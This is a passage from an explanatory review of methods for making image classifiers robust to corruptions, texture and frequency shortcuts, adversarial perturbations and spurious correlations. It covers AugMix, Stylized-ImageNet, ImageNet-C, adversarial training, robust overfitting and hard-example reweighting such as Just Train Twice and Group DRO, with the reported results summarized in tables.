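Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from a common problem: a network trained on one fixed distortion tends to memorize that distortion. Their method makes each altered picture different, in four steps:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. The strength of each operation is also random.
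2. Apply each chain to the original picture and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original, again with a random weight, so that the picture does not drift too far from its label.
4. Repeat the process to make a second altered picture, and add a penalty to the loss if the model's predictions differ between the original and the two altered versions.

The last step matters because an ordinary loss only trains the model to predict the right label for each picture. The penalty, based on a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence, also trains it to give similar probabilities for all three versions.

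Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur and other damage. The error of one network fell from 26.9% with ordinary training to 17.0% with random chains, and to 14.7% when they added the consistency penalty. Mixing chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method, with both, gave 11.2%. Adding mixup, a further form of blending, to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

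Another experiment added single wave patterns to the test pictures. Fine, high-frequency waves pushed the ordinary network's error above 80%. A network trained with Cutout was similarly sensitive, but one trained with AugMix was much less so. This suggests that AugMix made fine pixel patterns harder to use, so the network relied on them less.

### Replacing texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) targeted a broader kind of feature, texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its outline but may have brush strokes in place of fur. Because the painting is chosen at random, the new texture gives no information about the photograph's class.

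To find out whether a network uses texture or shape, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which the two disagree, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They counted how often people and networks chose the shape category, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| Observer | Shape choices |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 31.2% |
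| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.1% |
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, so the preference for texture came from the training data. The percentages leave out answers that matched neither category, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

A separate test supports the claim that repainting removes useful local texture. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The same design managed 10.0% when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted version.

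Training only on repainted pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Texture often carries information about the object. Training on both repainted pictures and ordinary photographs gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's.

### Measuring the effect on damaged pictures

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which has been the main test of these methods. The benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

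Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{k,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $k$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} E_{k,c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{k,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. It is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. An mCE of 70 therefore does not mean that the model gets 70% of the pictures wrong.

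Hendrycks and colleagues compared several training methods in their AugMix paper, after removing the AugMix operations that overlapped with the test corruptions. The CIFAR-10-C column gives the average error of four networks, and the other columns are for ResNet-50:

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C mCE | Error on clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0% | 80.6 | 23.9% |
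| Cutout | 30.2% | | |
| mixup | 23.5% | | |
| Stylized-ImageNet | | 73.3 | 27.2% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 68.4 | 22.4% |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | | 64.9 | 25.2% |

AugMix improved accuracy on both damaged and clean pictures. Adding repainting raised accuracy further on damaged pictures but lowered it somewhat on clean ones. Cutout improves accuracy on clean pictures but made CIFAR-10-C results slightly worse. This may be partly because Cutout trains models to handle hidden regions, which the benchmark doesn't test. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no hidden regions, shifts or rotations.

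The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper and 80.6 in the AugMix paper, so comparisons are safer within a paper than between papers. The benefit of repainting was about the same in both settings. Geirhos and colleagues reported that the score fell from 76.7 to 69.3 when they trained on ordinary and repainted pictures together, with gains on all 15 corruptions except zoom blur and changes in brightness. In separate distortion tests, a network trained only on repainted pictures handled blur worse than an ordinary one, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges.

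Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains to the network's reliance on shape, which survives most damage better than texture does. Their results fit this explanation, but the repainted pictures also exposed the network to a much wider range of textures, which may explain some or all of the gains.

These AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet scores date from 2018 and 2019. The nearest results from 2025 and 2026 measure different things, so none is a direct successor to AugMix's 68.4:

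- *AR2* (2025) reports a 10.1% improvement in mCE over AugMix, but it repairs a separate model for each target corruption. Clean error averaged 24.3%, against 22.4% for AugMix.
- *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports an mCE 4.2 points below that of a standard ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. It changes how the networks are combined, leaves the training data alone, and uses 19 corruptions.
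- *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 25.7% average accuracy on ImageNet-C for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and 26.3% when CLIP adapts during testing. CLIP's accuracy ranged from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changes in brightness.

Corrupted images remained difficult for CLIP, which was trained on a much broader set of images, but its results are accuracies and cannot be compared directly with an mCE. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level because the damage often hides the object. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds two test sets, one with 10 new corruptions and one with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects, which makes it harder for a method to do well just because it suits the original 15.

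### Aiming at a known shortcut

A network can score better on damaged pictures and still rely on shortcuts. One way to look for these shortcuts is to split a picture into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies from which the network can recognize a class, even when little of the object is visible.

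Random perturbations have had mixed effects on frequency shortcuts. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), AugMix weakened a shortcut for zebras but strengthened one for container ships, while Stylized-ImageNet created a new one for Siamese cats. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that AugMix and style augmentation made an 18-layer network use frequency shortcuts more overall on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Two perturbations designed to target frequencies reduced this use when combined, but each increased it when used alone. Disrupting one range of frequencies can push the network towards a shortcut in another.

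*DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) starts by finding which frequencies a trained network uses. For each class, a program removes one frequency at a time from that class's pictures and measures how much the network's performance drops. If the drop is large enough, the program lists the frequency; otherwise it removes the frequency permanently. The listed frequencies form a dominant frequency map, a mask that marks the frequencies the network needs to recognize that class.

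A new network then trains on pictures filtered through the wrong class's map. For a picture $x$ of class $i$, the altered picture is

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{F}[x] \odot M_k\big], \qquad k \neq i$$

The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits the picture into frequencies, the map $M_k$ keeps only those that mattered for class $k$, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into a picture. A picture of a truck might keep only the frequencies that the first network used for cats, but it is still labeled "truck", so those frequencies no longer indicate only cats. The "X" in the name is the percentage of training pictures filtered this way.

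Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C with 19 corruptions. The mCE values below are scaled so that an ordinary ResNet18 scores 100, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet-C scores. DFM-X altered 50% of the images for ResNet18 and 30% for ResNet34.

| Training method | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 mCE | ResNet34 accuracy | ResNet34 mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 100 | 79.8% | 90.2 |
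| DFM-X | 81.4% | 86.6 | 82.3% | 78.7 |
| AugMix | 83.5% | 76.4 | 83.7% | 79.7 |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 84.6% | 77.3 | 86.4% | 65.8 |

DFM-X helped on its own but usually less than AugMix, whose distortions look more like the test corruptions. Combining the two worked best for the larger network. For the smaller one, the combination raised average accuracy but made mCE slightly worse, and performance on blur in particular declined. The mapping algorithm, as the paper describes it, uses test-set pictures, so some information from the test set can reach the new network through the maps, which weakens the comparison.

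Targeted perturbations need more prior knowledge than random ones, and how much depends on how visible the shortcut is. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on skin cancer diagnosis in which researchers had to notice that coloured patches appeared in pictures of one class before they could add similar patches to pictures of the other. DFM-X works without anyone identifying the shortcut, but it needs class labels, a first trained network and the assumption that the shortcut lies in a specific set of frequencies.

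A frequency map also shows only what the network used, and that may include core features. For example, a zebra's stripes have a characteristic frequency and are a good reason to classify the animal as a zebra.

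## What do worst-case perturbations teach a model?

Training on worst-case perturbations makes a model rely less on features that a small, well-aimed change to the input can reverse. Training on random noise has little of this effect because noise rarely produces such a change. In image classifiers, worst-case training greatly improves accuracy under attack, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and takes several times as much computation. The features it favours are hard to change within the allowed limits, but they can still be spurious.

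### Minimizing the maximum loss

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

This is the worst-case loss averaged over the data, where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$, the budget, is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

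A common budget lets every number in the input change by at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, where colour values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8, a change that people hardly notice. Another budget limits the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number), so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Robust accuracy is accuracy when the attacker may make any change within the budget, so figures for different budgets are not comparable.

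If the loss is low for every change in $S$, no allowed attack can fool the model. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$. Mądry and colleagues trained one network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell sharply when attacks slightly exceeded that limit.

### The worst change to a linear model

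For a linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the worst change has an exact formula. A change $\delta$ adds $y\,w\cdot\delta$ to the margin, which is a sum of separate terms $y\,w_j\delta_j$. Since each $\delta_j$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each term can fall to $-\varepsilon|w_j|$ but no lower, and it does so at $\delta_j = -\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. The worst-case margin is therefore

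$$y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this formula to explain how tiny changes can cause so many errors. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst change lowers the margin by $\varepsilon m n$. Randomly changing each input by plus or minus $\varepsilon$ raises some terms and lowers others, so if the weights are equal in size, the margin typically shifts by only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so the worst change shifts the margin about 28 times as much as a typical random one. A linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean pictures and 99% on pictures attacked with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

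The formula resembles the penalty on large weights that Gaussian noise produces, but here the term is subtracted from the margin inside the loss. Once the margin is large, the log-loss is almost flat, so subtracting a little from the margin barely changes the loss. A penalty added to the loss doesn't fade as the margin grows. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, while a penalty on the absolute weights of the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left a network stuck at over 5% error on the training data.

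In the toy data set, an attack within this budget shrinks the core feature from 0.5 to $0.5-\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, a model that uses only the core feature still gets every attacked example right, so the min-max objective favours it in the end. But the model learns the core feature more slowly under attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and weights that start just above zero, the spurious weight initially grows 7.5 times as fast as the core weight, compared with 3.6 times in ordinary training. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, the attacker can reverse the core feature's sign in every example, and the best linear model uses only the spurious feature.

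### One step or many

No such formula exists for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate search. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as linear near the input and takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input rather than the weights. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss.

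On MNIST, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of pictures attacked in this way. After training on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on two types of random noise of the same maximum size, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked pictures. They describe adversarial training as hard example mining among noisy inputs, because it trains only on the noise that does damage. The adversarially trained network's average confidence on the attacked pictures it misclassified was still 81.4%.

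Projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues used, takes several smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then update the weights using the final picture.

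The CIFAR-10 attack used seven steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$. When $\varepsilon$ was large, networks trained on single-step attacks overfitted to the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and had no robustness to the multi-step attack. When $\varepsilon$ was small, the loss was often close enough to linear for a single step to work.

A multi-step search could still miss a much worse change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. This suggests that the search usually gets close to the highest loss that gradients can find, though it does not rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients do not lead to.

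The success of the single-step attack also popularized the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but that explanation is at best incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around each input. Ordinary images and their attacked versions lay in different linear regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

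### Robust and non-robust features

Another explanation attributes the weakness to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training data contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $g$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so under the worst allowed change:

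$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} \, y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature in their sense meets the left-hand condition but not the right-hand one. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, robust or not.

A feature can be robust in this sense without being core. In the toy data set, with a budget of $\varepsilon$ per feature, the robust usefulness is $1-2\varepsilon$ for the core feature and $0.9-\varepsilon/2$ for the spurious one, so the spurious feature is more robustly useful once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.07.

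To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. They first trained a network adversarially. Then, for each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels, in 1,000 steps, until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first picture. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. Because the random picture was unrelated to that label, any features the robust network ignored should no longer predict it.

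They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they built a second data set by the same procedure from an ordinary network. The attacks in this table limit the overall length of the change, and all the test pictures come from the original CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
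|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced a partly robust network when only the data was changed. Networks with a different design gave the same results, so the rebuilt pictures did not just encode the first network's weights. The procedure cannot replace adversarial training, though, because it requires an adversarially trained network.

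Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from non-robust features alone. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, every picture in the new training set looked mislabelled. When they chose the new class at random, a network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. When they always used the next class in the list, so that the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

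Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the random-label result. The tiny changes can carry a little robust information about the new class, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get some test accuracy from this information. The fixed-shift result is stronger evidence because learning the visible features would lower test accuracy. The experiment also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Across five network designs, attacks on the original network most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

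Not every adversarial example works through a useful feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and a classifier could learn nothing general from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### Feature purification

The data-set experiments suggest that adversarial training makes a network discard some features and keep others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that it instead cleans a small impurity out of almost every feature. They prove this for a two-layer network on artificial data in which each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

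$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j\,p_j + \text{noise}$$

Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero in any one input. A photograph of a car might contain a wheel, a window and a few edges, but not the thousands of other patterns in the dictionary. The label depends on a weighted sum of the coefficients.

After ordinary training, a typical successful neuron has weights of roughly this form:

$$w \approx p_j + c\sum_{j'\neq j} \pm\, p_{j'}, \qquad c \sim \frac{k}{d}$$

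A neuron learns one pattern, such as a wheel, plus a trace of every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call these traces a dense mixture. They build up because each step of gradient descent adds every pattern that correlates with the label on average, and all the patterns correlate with it at least slightly.

An ordinary input $x$ contains few patterns, so it activates the mixture by at most about $(k/d)\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the input's length. A perturbation $\delta$ that contains a little of every pattern activates it by about $(k/\sqrt{d})\lVert\delta\rVert$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times as much per unit length. With 10,000 patterns, a perturbation one hundredth as long as the input would activate the mixture about as much as the input could. The same direction is present in many neurons and in independently trained networks, which is another possible explanation of why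 attacks transfer.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training on such data produces a network with near-perfect clean accuracy and near-zero robust accuracy. Unlimited training data does not help, because clean inputs barely activate the mixture and gradient descent therefore leaves it in place. Attacked inputs do activate it, so further training on them removes it. The network then resists every attack within the budget, although its weights have changed only slightly overall. In experiments on CIFAR-10, most neurons in two deep networks also kept nearly the same direction after adversarial training. Attacks on the original networks looked like scattered noise, while attacks on the adversarially trained networks looked more like parts of real images.

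The theory does not explain the loss of clean accuracy. In the proof, removing the mixture barely lowers clean accuracy, and the final network is nearly perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. In the experiments, a 34-layer network had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy after ordinary training, compared with over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy after adversarial training. The relabelling experiments suggest a reason for the drop in clean accuracy, since they show that some of what an attack exploits also helps to classify ordinary pictures. Purification may still describe much of what happens inside the network, but the proof also depends on strong assumptions, including this kind of sparse data and neuron thresholds that rise on a fixed schedule.

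### The costs

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used could reach 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under their strongest attack. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied how much weight training gave to robustness relative to clean accuracy. In networks of 18 and 50 layers, more weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

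Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean data, but not always. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early tests on MNIST, it lowered the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate on clean data, but only robust training produces one that is also perfectly robust. Clean accuracy falls when non-robust features carry information that the robust ones lack.

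The extra computation is easier to predict. Each step of an attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. With seven steps per picture, plus the usual forward and backward pass to update the weights, training takes about eight times as many passes as it would without attacks. The network may also need to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against the multi-step attack learned to give the same answer for every picture, although the same networks could learn the task without attacks.

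Robust training may also need more data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which a single example is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input features. Their own explanation is that each example contains less usable information if training cannot use the non-robust features. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, cite experiments in which large amounts of unlabelled or generated data improved both ordinary and robust accuracy, but also proofs that more data can hurt in some simplified problems.

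CIFAR-10 results improved after 2017. All the results in this table are for $\varepsilon = 8$ with no extra training data, but the networks and attacks differ. AutoAttack combines several attacks, which gives a more reliable estimate of robustness than a single attack.

| Result | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step projected gradient descent |
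| Standard adversarial training, reported in 2023 | 85.9% | 53.4% | AutoAttack |
| Li and Spratling's best combination, 2023 | 89.0% | 58.2% | AutoAttack |

The result in the last row was the state of the art for training without extra data in January 2023. Tasks with more classes were much harder. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a model trained with Li and Spratling's method had 50.9% clean accuracy and 21.3% robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues used only nine broad classes in 2019, partly because robust training on all of ImageNet was difficult.

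### Robust overfitting

Part of the improvement came from stopping training earlier. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new pictures can peak and then fall while the loss on attacked training pictures keeps going down, whereas training for longer than necessary often does little harm in ordinary deep learning. Rice, Wong and Kolter found this robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

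A network can lose robustness during training while its clean accuracy rises, so choosing a version by clean accuracy alone can mean keeping a less robust one. In an 18-layer network that Li and Spratling trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 48.2% to 42.5% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.0%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the version of the network that scores highest. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone matched the gains from almost all the improvements to adversarial training that researchers had recently proposed. Those improvements may therefore have worked mainly by limiting overfitting. Rice's group also tried standard remedies for overfitting, including data augmentation, but none used alone did significantly better than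 early stopping.

### Adding random augmentation

Augmentation helped adversarial training surprisingly little, given that random changes to the pictures are a standard way to reduce overfitting in ordinary training. Several groups tried Cutout, mixup and similar methods with adversarial training and could not clearly beat simple flips and crops with early stopping. Mixup raised robust accuracy by less than 0.4 points. One group reported a large gain from AutoAugment, which combines transformations found by an automatic search, but two others found that the simple baseline did better.

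Li and Spratling found that most of that apparent gain came from a weak test, in which AutoAugment made the attack less effective at finding the network's mistakes. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with AutoAugment finished at 48.7%, only half a point above the baseline's peak.

They then separated two properties of augmentation. Hardness is how much an augmentation reduces robust accuracy when applied to test pictures:

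$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test pictures}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test pictures}}$$

A value above 1 means that the augmentation makes the pictures easier to attack. Diversity is how much the augmentation varies from one use to the next. Covering the same square in every picture can be as hard as covering a random square of the same size, but it is much less diverse.

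Harder augmentation reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point, it also raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and beyond that point both accuracies fell. More diverse augmentation at roughly the same hardness generally improved both. For instance, letting the covered square move greatly reduced the drop in robust accuracy at the end of training.

Li and Spratling used these results to design a sequence of random flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erased regions. Their new crop cuts a random rectangle out of the picture and places it at a random position on a blank background. These are the results for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack:

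| Augmentation | Peak robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop, in points | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and simple crops | 48.21% | 42.46% | 5.74 | 83.99% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 1.43 | 84.14% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 0.44 | 84.04% |
| Li and Spratling, strong version | 50.74% | 49.99% | 0.75 | 84.92% |

It is fair to compare a method's final robust accuracy with the baseline's peak of 48.21%, because early stopping already achieves that peak. Cutout ends just below that peak, consistent with the earlier failures, while Li and Spratling's method ends 1.78 points above it. AutoAugment has the smallest drop but a lower final accuracy, so a small drop does not by itself make a network more robust.

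Well-chosen augmentation reduces robust overfitting but doesn't always prevent it. On a much larger network, the strong version of the augmentation still lost 1.82 points by the end of training, compared with 5.20 for standard adversarial training. The weaker version lost 0.20 points when Li and Spratling combined it with a method that also trains against worst-case changes to the weights.

How hard an augmentation should be also depends on the size of the network. The best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide for the 18-layer network but 8 for a narrow 34-layer network. On the narrow network, AutoAugment finished at 43.3%, below the baseline's peak of 45.1%, while Li and Spratling's method finished at 45.7%. An augmentation that helps one network can be too hard for another, which may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier studies.

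## What happens when hard examples are sampled more often?

Sampling hard examples more often gives extra weight to the cases a model currently gets wrong. If those are the cases where a shortcut fails, accuracy on the worst group can rise a lot. On Waterbirds, it rose from 73% to between 76% and 91%, depending on the method, while average accuracy usually fell by a few points. But in a network large enough to fit every training example, the extra weight can lose its effect as training continues, so most of these methods also stop training early, regularize strongly or treat the last layer separately.

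### Methods that use only the loss

Boosting is the oldest of these methods. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines them in a weighted vote. If a classifier has a weighted error rate of $e$, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example the classifier got wrong by $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$ and divides the weight of every other example by the same factor. The misclassified examples then make up exactly half of the total weight.

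Suppose the first classifier on the toy data set relies on the spurious feature. Its error rate is 5%, so the factor is about 4.4, and the next classifier trains on an even mix of majority and minority examples. The spurious feature has no predictive value on that mix, so the second classifier has to use the core feature. AdaBoost needs no group labels here because the misclassified examples are exactly the minority examples.

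Focal loss makes a similar adjustment within a single model. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* for a task in which almost every candidate region of a picture is easy background. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, the loss is

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an example predicted at 0.9 keeps $(0.1)^2$, or 1%, of its ordinary loss, and one predicted at 0.5 keeps 25%.

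For the toy model with $a=b=1$, focal loss raises the minority's share of the total loss from 53% to 99%. But that model still has a slightly lower average focal loss than the model with $a=1$ and $b=0$ (0.057 against 0.068), though the gap is much narrower than under the ordinary loss (0.16 against 0.47). Focal loss also makes no difference at the first step. Both weights are then zero, so every example has $p=0.5$ and the spurious weight still grows 3.6 times as fast as the core weight. Any method that relies on the current loss has this limit, because no example is harder than another until the model has learned something.

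Hard example mining, which trains only on the highest-loss examples in each batch, is closely related to minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. On the toy data set, which model has the lower CVaR depends on $\alpha$. The core-only model has a CVaR of 0.47 for any $\alpha$, while the model with $a=b=1$ has a CVaR of 1.70 for $\alpha=5\%$, 0.48 for $\alpha=20\%$ and 0.24 for $\alpha=50\%$. If $\alpha$ is much larger than the minority's share of the data, easy examples dilute the average and using the shortcut gives a lower CVaR again.

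### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a fixed set of errors in place of one that changes at every step:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
3. Make a new training set with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
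4. Train a second network on this set.

The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i\in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i\notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The first stage has to be short, since a network that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. The best settings were 60 passes and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, and one pass and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA. In this version of CelebA, the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the spurious feature is gender, the reverse of their roles in the learning-rate experiments.

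Each data set has four groups. Enrichment in the table below is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data:

| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment in error set | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 15.9 | 72.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 7.0 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 2.4 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 0.02 | 99.3% |
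| Blond men | 1% | 10.4 | 47.2% |
| Blond women | 14% | 5.4 | 89.1% |
| Men who are not blond | 41% | 0.3 | 99.3% |
| Women who are not blond | 44% | 0.01 | 95.1% |

The error set caught 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). But multiplying the first two columns shows that waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut works, make up about half of the Waterbirds error set, and blond women make up about three quarters of the CelebA error set. Both groups have the rarer label. A network that has seen mostly landbirds tends to predict "landbird", so it also gets some waterbirds on water wrong.

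These examples are useful. Worst-group accuracy dropped on both data sets when Liu and colleagues removed either the examples that agree with the spurious correlation or the ones that conflict with it from the error set. They kept the value of $\lambda$ they had tuned for the full error set, which may account for part of the drop. They also used the true group labels to upsample only the conflicting groups, and worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below Just Train Twice. In CelebA, the conflicting groups include non-blond women, who already make up 44% of the data and whom an ordinary network classifies well.

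The mix of groups in the error set mattered more than the individual pictures. Swapping every picture in the Waterbirds error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Keeping the set of hard examples fixed for long stretches also helped. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 passes, 72.1% every 20 passes, and 88.6% every 50 passes, which was slightly better than never updating it. CVaR training recomputes its hardest examples at every step, and on Waterbirds the set kept shifting between groups, at some points including as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

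### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, the method from the Waterbirds paper, is usually called Group DRO. It needs a group label for every training example and minimizes the worst group's loss:

$$\max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,:\,g_i=g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

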